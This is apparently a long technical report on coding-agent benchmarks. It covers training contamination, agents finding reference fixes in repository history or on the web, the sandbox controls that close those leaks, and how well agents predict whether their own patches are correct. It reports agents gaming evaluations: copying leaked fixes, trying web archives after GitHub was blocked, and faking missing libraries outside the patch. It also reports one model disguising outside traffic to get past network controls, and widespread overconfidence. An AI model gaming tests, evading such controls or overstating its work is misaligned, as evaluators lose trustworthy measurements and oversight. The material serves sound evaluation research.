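| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Rewording the description by itself left two models' scores unchanged and lowered a third model's by two points, so rewriting the issues in an old benchmark probably does little to remove contamination. Renaming lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

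Renaming might make code harder to understand, since "query" is a more informative name in a database library than "ledger". Chen and colleagues therefore disguised 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 17.3% of them both with and without the changes. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the sample was small. The same model had lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and a similar loss on the newer tasks would have been only four or five tasks, which could be hidden by chance.

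Even if the whole drop comes from lost familiarity, that may be familiarity with the codebase rather than with the fixes. In one example, an agent quickly found the right part of Django by searching for familiar names. After the names were changed, it needed 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch. Knowing where code is in Django also helps an agent fix new Django bugs, so the lower scores better indicate how an agent would do in an unfamiliar repository than how much contamination inflated the original scores.

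### How much exposure raises a score

Suppose a model has seen the solutions to 65% of a benchmark's tasks. If its agent would have solved 90% of those tasks anyway and exposure raises this to 95%, the overall score rises by only about 3 points. If exposure raises the agent's success on them from 30% to 60%, the score rises by almost 20. In general, the inflation is

*e* × (*b* − *a*)

where *e* is the share of tasks the model has seen, *b* is the agent's success rate on those tasks, and *a* is the rate it would have had without seeing them. The probes give an estimate of *e*. The difficulty is *a*, because nobody can make a model forget a task and try again. Training a second copy of the model without the tasks would answer the question, but it is far too expensive for most models.

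Wu and colleagues tried to separate the tasks that each model had probably seen from the rest. They first tested whether the model could complete rare strings from a repository more often than expected by chance. If it could, they checked whether the fix was still in the code at the model's *training cutoff*, the date when its training data ends. They validated the method on three models whose training data is public, where it gave contaminated examples higher scores than clean ones about 90% of the time.

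For most of the ten best Verified entries examined, the method flagged 326 of the 500 tasks and left 174 unflagged. The top entry, the agent TRAE, solved 78.8% of all the tasks and 74.7% of those 174. The tenth entry's solve rate was 70.4% on all the tasks and 62.1% on the unflagged ones.

Part of this fall occurs because the remaining tasks are harder, not because of memory. Tasks that would take a person one to four hours make up 14% of the 174 remaining tasks, compared with 8% of the full set. If TRAE had kept its original success rate at each level of difficulty, it would have scored 76.3% on the remaining tasks. The change in difficulty therefore accounts for over half of TRAE's fall and, by the same calculation, a little over a third of the tenth entry's.

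Wu and colleagues report that contamination matters more on difficult tasks, since all ten entries lost over 20% of their original success rate on the one-to-four-hour group. But that group has only 42 tasks. TRAE solved 10 of the 17 flagged tasks and 9 of the other 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ten entries also attempted largely the same tasks, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

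Seeing a fix in training also doesn't guarantee that an agent will solve the task. All ten agents failed 30 of the tasks whose fixes their models had probably seen, most often because they edited the wrong part of the code. Among the best entries for each model, the relative difference between scores on all tasks and on unflagged tasks shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. Wu and colleagues suggest that newer models may depend less on memory. The difference also can't be as large when an agent solves most of both the flagged and unflagged tasks.

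By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on Verified, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That leaves 15 failures, so the model passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks in which OpenAI found serious flaws. As with the broken SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the score doesn't show whether the model remembered what the tests required or guessed it.

### Using new tasks

The obvious remedy is to use changes that projects merged after the model's training cutoff. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated system for collecting them. It also addresses contamination of the scaffold. Teams often develop their scaffolds on SWE-bench tasks, so they may unintentionally tune the prompts and tools to that benchmark.

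The SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard for February 2026 had 57 tasks from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and the tenth-ranked model scored 60.0%. The site gives a standard error of 0.66 points for the top score, which is far too small to include the uncertainty from using only 57 tasks. A 95% Wilson interval for one run with that score would be about 52% to 76%. Using only recent changes leaves few tasks, which makes it harder to rank agents with similar scores.

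Changing the tasks each month also makes progress harder to follow. In February, SWE-rebench also removed its 80-step limit, stopped showing models worked demonstrations, and began supplying the names of some functions that the tests call. A higher score than in January could come from any of these changes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that a drop in score from an old benchmark to a new one cannot isolate the effect of memory, because the tasks differ, and that a fresh task can still have weak tests.

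The solutions to new tasks can end up in the training data of later models. SWE-bench-Live (2025) started with 1,319 tasks created after 2024 and grew to 1,565 within about a month. Those tasks were useful for testing the models of the time, but a model trained in 2026 may well have seen the fixes. SWE-rebench marks a result as possibly contaminated if any task is older than the model's release, which is cautious because training data usually ends some time before release. Both projects were still adding tasks in October 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026).

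### Keeping the tasks private

Tasks from private repositories can stay out of public training data for longer. Besides its public tasks, SWE-Bench Pro has 276 commercial tasks from 18 startup codebases and 858 held-out tasks. Scale AI reports that in 2025 GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the commercial ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%.

Contamination is one possible reason for the lower scores on the commercial tasks, but startup code may also be harder to work with. Chance could also account for some of the difference. By the simple formula, the 95% interval is about 3 to 13 points for GPT-5's fall and just below zero to about 10 for Claude's. By June 2026, the best scores on Scale AI's leaderboards for Deng and colleagues' benchmark were 59.1% on the public tasks and 47.1% on the commercial ones. Those scores came from different models, so the 12-point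 difference doesn't show how much any one model's score fell.

The public tasks have weaker protection. They come from projects with licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the source code. Scale AI expected this requirement to discourage companies from training on the code. OpenAI's probes still found some contamination, but it was much rarer than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch word for word.

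Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, builds private tasks from its own engineers' work. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company links code in its repositories to the requests that led agents to write it. The request becomes the task description, and the committed code becomes the reference solution. Cursor replaces tasks every few months, and Jain reports that the resulting rankings match users' experience better than public benchmarks do.

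Outsiders can't check that claim or inspect the tasks for the kinds of faults that OpenAI, Scale AI and others found in public benchmarks by reading the descriptions, running the tests and examining the patches. Cursor also sells access to the agents it ranks, which is a reason to want independent checks. A benchmark owner could let a few outside reviewers see the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, though each additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely. Testing a commercial model also means sending the tasks to the company that runs it, which could then train on them.

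### When an agent is tested on its own project

A team can avoid most contamination from public code by testing an agent on the team's private repository. But if the agent already works on that repository, it may have seen the answers in other ways.

Many scaffolds let an agent keep notes between sessions. After fixing `parse_date`, an agent might leave a useful note such as "Keep the time zone offset when parsing dates, including negative ones." If the team later turns the fix into a replay task and leaves the notes in place, the agent can read the answer before it looks at the code. This inflates the score just as training on the fix would. Project instructions such as AGENTS.md can cause the same problem if someone updated them after the fix.

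Restoring the notes and instructions to their versions from just before the change is better than deleting all the notes, which would also remove legitimate knowledge, such as how to run the tests. If the notes have no history, the team can run each task with and without them. If the notes improve results on old tasks but not on changes made after the last note, that would suggest they contain solutions, although general advice that has gone out of date could produce the same pattern.

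The agent may also have written some of the code in the project's history. According to Jain, CursorBench already takes its reference solutions from code that agents helped produce. Users in the SWE-chat sessions committed more than half of the agents' code, so other teams' histories probably contain a good deal of agent-written code too.

A history that includes the agent's own changes is a less independent standard for judging it. An agent that wrote the original fix will tend to choose the same names and formats again, so it may pass tests that reject an equally good patch from a different agent. If it also wrote the tests, they may contain the same mistakes as its code, like the date tests that tried only plus signs. If reviewers missed such a mistake, the agent can repeat it when the team replays the change and still pass.

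This argument follows from how replay tasks work, but there seems to be no published measurement of how much the effect raises scores. A team can look for it by recording who wrote each reference patch and its tests, then comparing several agents on changes written by people and on changes written by one of the agents. If that agent leads the others by much more on its own changes, the repository's history probably gives it an advantage.

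## Solutions the agent can find during the test

A model that never saw the time zone fix in training can still copy it if the agent can find it during the test. *Runtime leakage* is access to the known solution while the agent is working on the task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this "solution contamination" and notes that it can happen even on tasks newer than the model. Using fresh tasks therefore protects only against training contamination.

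Runtime leakage is easier to study than training contamination. An agent's transcript records the files it read and the pages it opened, whereas memorised code leaves no trace there. An evaluator can also block access to the fix and run the same model again, which gives a direct estimate of its success rate without exposure. That estimate is hard to obtain for training contamination.

### Where an agent can find the fix

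The nearest copy of the solution is often in the repository the agent is working on. Restoring the old code does not delete the later commits, so the date fix and its tests may still be in the stored history. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that in 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from one collection, the finished code was still on the project's main branch. According to *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), the first release of CL-Bench, another benchmark with hidden tests, left later fixes in the agent's workspace and put the hidden tests there before the agent began. Nobody can tell from the overall scores whether earlier agents used those fixes or tests.

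The public web has more copies of the solution, in places such as the original pull request, later releases of the package and sites that republish benchmark answers. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a SWE-Bench Pro task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to add a feature to OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, for importing records from another database. The agent downloaded the public repository, found the commit that added this feature and copied the finished files from it.

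Some solutions get into the test by accident. *Avalon-M1* found reference solutions in the error messages and other feedback that agents received. In an earlier version of *DoGBench*, a benchmark for writing software documentation, agents copied from other agents' previous attempts in 6% of runs because the agents shared a host machine (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026).

Agents can also find the solutions when the tasks are private. Superconductor, a company that makes a workspace for coding agents, built tasks from ten of its own pull requests. Rajendhran reports in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* that agents retrieved the original solution in 49 of 339 attempts. They reused it directly in 32 of these and relied on it without copying it in the other 17. The agents had ordinary access to the company's repository, so they could find the solution in the project's history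 or its pull requests.

### Cursor's runs with and without access

Cursor measured how much this access raises scores. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an auditing agent that read 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, the model's highest effort setting. The auditor saw the task and the full transcript, but not whether the patch had passed. It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all runs, Opus had found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web, and in 9% it had found the fix in the repository's history.

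Sometimes the environment gave the agent a reason to look for an existing fix. In one task from another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The installed copy of jq was newer than the bug, so it worked correctly. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug, which made it more inclined to search for the fix.

Cursor then repeated the benchmark with the history sealed and network access limited to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point.

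#### Why 63% and 14 points can both be right

Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix for 63% of the tasks it solved, but its score fell only 14 points when access was blocked, because it could have solved many of those tasks anyway. Its original score of 87.1% corresponds to about 637 solved tasks, about 401 with a retrieved fix and 236 without. With access blocked, it solved about 534. If it solved the same 236 tasks again and still failed the tasks it had originally failed, the other 298 successes came from the 401 tasks with retrieved fixes. On that assumption, Opus 4.8 Max could solve about 74% of those 401 tasks without retrieving the fix.

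If every retrieved fix had counted as a failure, Opus 4.8 Max would have scored 32%, compared with 73.0% when it couldn't retrieve fixes. An evaluator might still fail the runs that retrieved a fix as a penalty for breaking a rule, but the score would then badly underestimate the agent's ability to write patches.

Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern while preparing the task repairs for SWE-Bench Pro V2. A frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them, or 68%. The 114 tasks it no longer solved make up 15.6% of the 731-task benchmark, close to the 14-point fall in Cursor's test.

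Some of those 114 tasks might have failed on a second attempt even with GitHub available, since agents' results vary from run to run. Counting changes in both directions helps separate this variation from the effect of access. Dan and colleagues report both counts for SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate revision of the benchmark that blocks code-hosting sites and hides test files. Under these restrictions, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while 15 of its failures became passes. If access had made no difference, the two numbers should have been about equal, so chance can explain only a small part of the loss. The net loss of 171 tasks is larger than the roughly 103 in Cursor's test, but the models and restrictions may have differed.

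Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because Jain cites the leaks in public benchmarks as one reason to prefer private ones such as CursorBench. But the results are also unfavourable to Cursor, whose own model had the largest fall on SWE-Bench Pro. The findings from the two revised benchmarks also make it unlikely that the main result is an artefact of Cursor's methods.

The size of the fall is less certain. Cursor's restricted version removed the fix, but it also removed the project's older history and access to most of the web, so agents may have lost some legitimate help. Jain also gives no error rate for the auditor.

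### Some agents look much more often than others

Leaked solutions can distort rankings as well as inflate scores, because some agents gain much more from them than others. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 with ordinary access, but only 6.0 points higher when access was restricted so that agents could not look up the fixes. In Superconductor's test, Grok 4.5 had retrieved the solution in 20 of its 30 attempts. After the company closed the leaks and reran the affected attempts, one Grok configuration fell from first place to eighth.

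Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve fixes far more often. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the agency's older transcripts and found that agents had succeeded by retrieving code in only 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified runs, though they call this a lower bound. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, had to discard their early runs on the same benchmark because agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the fix in 71% of those runs.

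But the trend isn't uniform. Claude Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.8, yet it contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs when Dan and colleagues left the network open. Jain found generally smaller gaps for GPT models than for recent Claude models. These tests used different instructions and scaffolds.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of project history separately, with internet access switched off. It ran each model five times on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and compared the original environments with copies that contained the same files but no later history. Without the later history, Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, although it had barely changed in Cursor's test. Most of the other models in the main comparison changed by about a point or less. The Opus 4.6 results may differ between the two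 tests because Gupta and colleagues' prompt encouraged Claude models to use their tools many times, which could have led Opus 4.6 to explore the history more.

They also showed directly that a prompt can have this effect. With the original history available, Qwen3.6 27B scored 51.4% under the usual prompt and 66.8% when told to study a file's history before editing. Without the later history, it scored 49.7%. A real team might reasonably give an agent the same instruction, because old commits often explain why code looks the way it does, but in the leaky environment the instruction led the agent to the answer.

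Gupta and colleagues found that successful Opus 4.6 runs had opened the exact commit containing the fix on 4.7% of the tasks, which is less than the 6.9-point fall in score. An agent can also learn the solution from a nearby commit or a later version of the file, and they did not count those cases. For GPT-5.4, the count was 5.3% but the score fell only 3.3 points, presumably because the model could have solved some of those tasks without looking. The best way to estimate the effect on the score is therefore to run the test again with the leak closed, since a count of retrieved fixes can be too high or too low.

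### What each control secures

| Control | What it prevents or detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the history at the task date | Reading the fix in later commits | Copies on the web |
| Restrict network access | Fetching the fix from outside | Copies already in the environment |
| Grade the patch in a fresh environment | Passing because of changes outside the patch | False or copied code inside the patch |
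| Read the transcripts | Retrieval by routes nobody expected | Retrieval that the reviewer fails to recognise |

Cutting the history means removing every later commit, including those on other branches. Cursor and the Center for AI Safety go further, giving the agent a repository with a single commit and restoring the original history for grading. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own model tests, removes only the history after the date of the issue. Keeping the earlier history is closer to real work, because a programmer fixing `parse_date` could look up why somebody wrote the function that way. But the evaluator has to be sure that nothing later remains.

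Blocking a few well-known sites is often not enough. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a model in training at the AI company Poolside suddenly improved on SWE-Bench Pro. The model had been finding fixes in the project history. After the team removed the later commits, agents looked on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives and package registries, though not always successfully. Liu, Silva and colleagues hid project names in the earlier version of their benchmark, but 31% of runs still found the original pull request.

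It is safer to block all network access and then allow only what the task needs. Cursor allowed package registries so that agents could install software, but a registry may also offer a later release of the project that contains the fix. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the agent can reach only the model that runs it while it works. The evaluators open the network beforehand to prepare the environment, and again during grading because 32 tasks download software when their tests run.

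When network restrictions kept agents in V2 from downloading a library that their code needed, some built a fake version of it outside the patch. Their work then passed the tests in the environment they had altered. Dan and colleagues therefore copy only the patch into a fresh environment and run the tests there, where these patches failed. A fake library inside the patch would be copied too, so reviewers also inspect patches for suspicious additions.

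Transcripts show whether the other controls worked. After Superconductor sealed its tasks, Rajendhran's team read the new transcripts and found no reference to the original fixes or any later commit, though two agents had tried to fetch more history. Reviewers need a clear rule for distinguishing normal debugging, which includes reading old commits, from a leak, in which the agent reads the future fix. *FrogNano* (2026) gives a judging model this distinction and warns that confusing the two is the most common cause of false alarms.

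CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that reviewing models became more reliable when they could see the intended solution. It also recommends using several reviewing models, checking their findings by hand and starting with a reviewer that flags too much. Extra flags take time to check, but they are easier to correct than leaks that nobody notices.

None of these controls stops an agent from writing the fix from memory, so a score on old public tasks can still be too high even when the test environment is sealed.

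### When looking up the fix is good engineering

Suppose a company still uses an old release of the calendar library and discovers the time zone bug. The best agent for the company would probably find that the maintainers had already fixed it, then install the new version or copy the fix. Writing a new solution would take longer and leave the company with its own version of the code to maintain. To show that an agent can deal with known faults in old software, a test should let it search for existing fixes.

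When the bug was new, the maintainers had no fix to find. Most replay tasks use old bugs as substitutes for new ones, so their scores should reflect what an agent can do when nobody has solved the problem yet. Opus 4.8 Max's lower score, measured without access to the fixes, is therefore the better guide to its work on new bugs of the same kind.

The rule for knowledge from training also suits these tests. An agent may use anything a programmer could have found at the time, including documentation, earlier commits and the source code of other libraries, but not a later release of the same project. A fully offline test is stricter than this rule and may underestimate an agent that is good at finding relevant information. CAISI still ran its coding tests offline because agents had mostly used the internet to install packages, which evaluators can install in advance. Evaluators could also supply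 saved copies of documentation from before the task date, though this takes more preparation.

Some searches are hard to classify even with a clear rule. Adams and colleagues describe an agent working on a task in path tracing, a method of rendering images. The agent found a small published program that solved a similar problem and drew on it without copying it directly. They were reluctant to call this cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill.

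A score can also be invalid even if the agent did nothing wrong. Hamin and Edelman define cheating by its effect on the measurement, so their definition can cover an agent that broke no stated rule. If the prompt has no rule about later commits, an agent that reads them may simply be doing thorough research. If the prompt forbids reading them and the agent does so anyway, that is evidence that it does not reliably follow instructions. Poolside added such a prohibition, which reduced copying by one version of its model but did not stop it. In V2, Gemini went further and disguised a request for outside software as traffic to its own model, but the network controls blocked it. Evaluators can learn more about whether agents respect limits from incidents like these than from the resolve rate.

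Published scores often come from tests with different rules on what the agent can access. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) notes that SWE-bench leaves network policy to the scaffold. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and learned only from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without. A team comparing two published scores should therefore check what each agent could access before attributing the difference to skill.

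Another option is to use tasks that have no existing fix for the agent to find. According to *XRepoSkill* (2026), DeepSWE's tasks ask for changes that the original projects never made. But because the maintainers never reviewed or merged a solution, the evaluator has to write the tests and decide what counts as correct.

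## How well agents predict whether their own patches are correct

Fair tests in a sealed environment can show how often an agent succeeds on old tasks, but not whether its patch for a new bug is correct. The first estimate a maintainer gets of that may be the agent's own. To measure how accurate the agent's estimates are, an evaluator asks it how likely its patches for replay tasks are to be correct, runs the hidden tests, and compares the answers with the results.

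The estimates can be good in two ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the patches it rates at 80% are correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to rate correct patches higher than wrong ones. A team needs calibration to decide whether a patch is safe enough to merge without review, and discrimination to decide which patches to review first.

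### Three measures on ten patches

Suppose an agent writes ten patches for the calendar library, and six of them are correct. The table shows three sets of ratings the agent might give them.

| Ratings | Six correct patches | Four wrong patches | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | All 0.6 | All 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | Four at 0.8, two at 0.4 | One at 0.8, three at 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
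| High | All 0.95 | All 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the rating *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct patch and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

A lower Brier score is better. With the steady ratings of 0.6, each correct patch contributes (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, and each wrong one contributes 0.36, which gives an average of 0.24. An agent that always states its true success rate *r* gets a score of *r*(1 − *r*). An agent with a higher score than that would have done better to state *r* for every patch.

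*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. The evaluator sorts the ratings into bins, finds the gap between the average rating and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more patches. In the mixed set, four of the five patches rated 0.8 are correct, as are two of the five rated 0.4, so neither bin has a gap. In the high set, the gap is 0.05 in the bin with the six correct patches and 0.85 in the bin with the four wrong ones, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.37. Putting all ten patches in one bin would give an ECE of 0.31, so results with different bins aren't strictly comparable.

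*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one wrong patch in which the correct patch has the higher rating, with each tie counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. Six correct and four wrong patches make 24 pairs. In the mixed set, the correct patch has the higher rating in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

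A low calibration error doesn't show that an agent can tell its good patches from its bad ones. An agent that gives every patch the same rating is perfectly calibrated if that rating matches the share of its patches that are correct, but the ratings are useless for choosing between patches. Another agent might rate its patches too high, and so be badly calibrated, yet never rate an incorrect patch above 0.9. A team that noticed this pattern could merge every patch rated above 0.9 without merging an incorrect one.

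### What three agents predicted

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both qualities on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a separate session of the same model estimated the probability of success before, during and after the attempt. Before the attempt, the session was shown the task description and the original code; during it, the steps taken so far; and afterwards, the finished patch, already applied to the code. In a variant of the last condition, the prompt told the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

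| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

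All three models predicted far more success than they achieved. Their predictions after the work had Brier scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, where lower is better. If each model had stated its true success rate for every patch, the scores would have been 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. Even in its best condition, each model scored worse than this. Agreement between the models didn't make their predictions reliable either. Before the work, all three made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

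The agent's ratings also discriminated poorly between correct and wrong patches. An AUROC of 0.60 means that the agent rates a correct patch higher than a wrong one 60% of the time. Suppose a team has an agent that succeeds 35% of the time and merges only the half of its patches that it rates highest. If the ratings of correct and wrong patches follow normal curves of the same width, about 41% of the merged patches will be correct. That is slightly better than the 35% expected from picking at random, but far too low for the team to skip review.

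Each model's predictions had a higher AUROC before the work than after it, even though the model had more information afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from what made the task hard. For example, one task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the model gave a 45% chance of success because it would have to know the exact name that the underlying browser engine used for the setting. After reading a tidy patch, it gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

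This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. None of the differences between the two stages was statistically significant. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The results for three models changed in the same direction, but this is weak evidence because all three were tested on the same 100 tasks.

In the estimating sessions, the models could read and search the repository but, unlike most coding agents, could not run anything. The results therefore show how well a model judges a patch by reading it. An agent that had just seen the results of its own test runs would have more evidence. The models also overestimated other models' patches, so leniency towards their own work can't be the main explanation for the overestimates.

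#### Doubt that carries no information

The estimates made during the work fell as the runs went on. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters. Its true success rate was 27%, so its average estimate would have been almost exactly right at some point between the last two checks. But like the steady ratings in the ten-patch example, its estimates barely separated successful runs from failed ones. Its AUROC was 0.52 at both of the last two checks, and its confidence fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded (by 46 points) than in those that failed (by 38).

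Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the two later checks, though it still predicted 67% success near the end.

#### Looking for bugs

Asking the model to look for bugs lowered its predictions by 12 to 15 points. Sometimes the model found a real fault this way. One patch that failed, written for the book catalogue OpenLibrary, added a field to the list of data that a search should fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that a later function left the field out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

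Prompting a model to look for bugs in its patch can help in two ways. It can lower the model's ratings of all patches, which improves calibration if the model is overconfident, or it can lower its ratings of wrong patches more than its ratings of correct ones, which improves discrimination. GPT-5.2-Codex showed only the first effect, with ratings falling by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 points on patches that failed. The ratings fell by 5 and 18 points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 8 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.5. The larger drops on failed patches suggest that searching for bugs gave these two models some information about which patches were wrong, but so few patches succeeded that the differences could be due to chance.

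If pessimism is all the prompt adds, arithmetic can supply it more cheaply. *Platt scaling* takes past ratings with known outcomes and fits a curve that converts each rating *s* into a corrected probability:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

Fitting *a* and *b* to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary ratings reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01. Having the model look for bugs reduced it only to 0.30 and cost more than twice as much per patch as an ordinary review.

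Despite the 0.01, the corrected ratings are accurate only on average, and the team still doesn't know which patches to trust. As long as *a* is positive, the curve keeps the patches in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Because the original ratings barely separated good patches from bad, nearly all the corrected ones must lie close to 35%. The team also needs past outcomes to fit the curve, and should check the result on tasks left out of the fit.

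### Could faulty tests explain the gap?

Kaddour and colleagues counted a patch as successful if it passed SWE-Bench Pro's tests, but OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. When an agent's prediction disagreed with the test results, the agent may have been right.

In the case most favourable to the agents, 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the tests rejected a correct patch on every one. Actual success rates would then rise by 30 points, to 65%, 52% and 57%. The predictions after the work were 73%, 77% and 61%, so all three models would still have been overconfident, although Claude's gap of 4 points could be due to chance.

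That case holds only if the sample contains the same share of broken tasks as the benchmark, every agent wrote correct patches for all 30 of them while failing at least half of the 70 sound tasks, and no wrong patch passed. It is more reasonable to assume that the agents were about equally good at both kinds of task. If all their passes came from the 70 sound tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex solved half of those, and at the same rate it would have written correct patches for 15 of the broken ones. True success rates would then be 50% for GPT, 31% for Gemini and 39% for Claude, which leaves gaps of more than 20 points.

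Weak tests have the opposite effect, because they let wrong patches pass. The Rogan–Gladen formula, using the error rates Datacurve measured for SWE-Bench Pro, gives true success rates of about 39%, 20% and 27%, almost the same as the raw rates. Those error rates are doubtful, but no realistic correction seems to eliminate the overconfidence.

Faulty tests also make agents look worse at telling correct patches from incorrect ones, since an agent gets no credit for giving a high rating to a correct patch that the tests reject. In the extreme case, where 30 of GPT-5.2-Codex's 65 failed patches were actually correct, even a perfect judge would score an AUROC of only 0.77. If the model rated those 30 patches about as highly as the ones that passed, its measured 0.58 would correspond to a true AUROC of about 0.65. The model may therefore judge its patches somewhat better than its measured score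 suggests, but not by enough to change how a team should use it.

### Forecasts before and during a task

If an agent forecasts whether it will succeed before it starts a task, a team can avoid work that will probably fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested such forecasts on 1,140 short Python tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Only the Claude models improved from one to the next, and several of them still did worse than some Llama and GPT models.

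In a second experiment, the models had to act on their forecasts. Each model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. It gained a dollar for each accepted job it completed successfully and lost a dollar for each one it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every job.

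GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all the jobs despite seeing its failures accumulate, so its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of them, and its profit rose. It had hardly improved at telling feasible jobs from infeasible ones, but its greater caution let it use its existing ability to rank them. An agent with ratings like the high set in the ten-patch example can rank jobs perfectly and still lose money, because its ratings make every job look worth taking. All the models chose fairly rationally given their own estimates, but the estimates were wrong.

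In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and forecast after every tool call whether they would succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their ability to tell successes from failures. Later it also rose slowly on the tasks they were failing, and that ability fell below its starting level. Only four of the ten models could tell successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first step. Models with extra reasoning did no better than the others.

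Claude models grew more confident during the work in one study and less confident in the other. The two studies used different models and also asked different questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own chances, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate session to check an unfinished run for signs of confusion. Unfinished work naturally looks unconvincing to someone asked to look for trouble. A change in an agent's confidence during a run may therefore reflect the wording of the request more than the state of the code.

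### Newer models

The agents in those studies are old by now, and later ones succeed more often, which alone makes them look better calibrated. If an agent always gives each patch a 90% chance of being correct, its calibration error is 55 points when it succeeds 35% of the time and 17 points when it succeeds 73% of the time, even though its judgment hasn't changed.

The results in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern. The study collected 900 runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 on some of the harder Verified tasks, where the agents succeeded 73% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol then read each run and estimated the probability of success, with an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.57. On a set of office tasks, where the same agents succeeded only 39% of the time, its ECE was 0.58. Because one model judged other models' work, these tests measure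 self-assessment only indirectly.

The same study has an example of good calibration without discrimination. One method read confidence from the probabilities that a smaller model, Qwen-3.8 27B, assigned to the text of the agent's last action. Its ECE on the coding tasks was 0.10, about half that of asking a model directly, but its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Most of its ratings were close to the overall success rate, so they were accurate on average but didn't help distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

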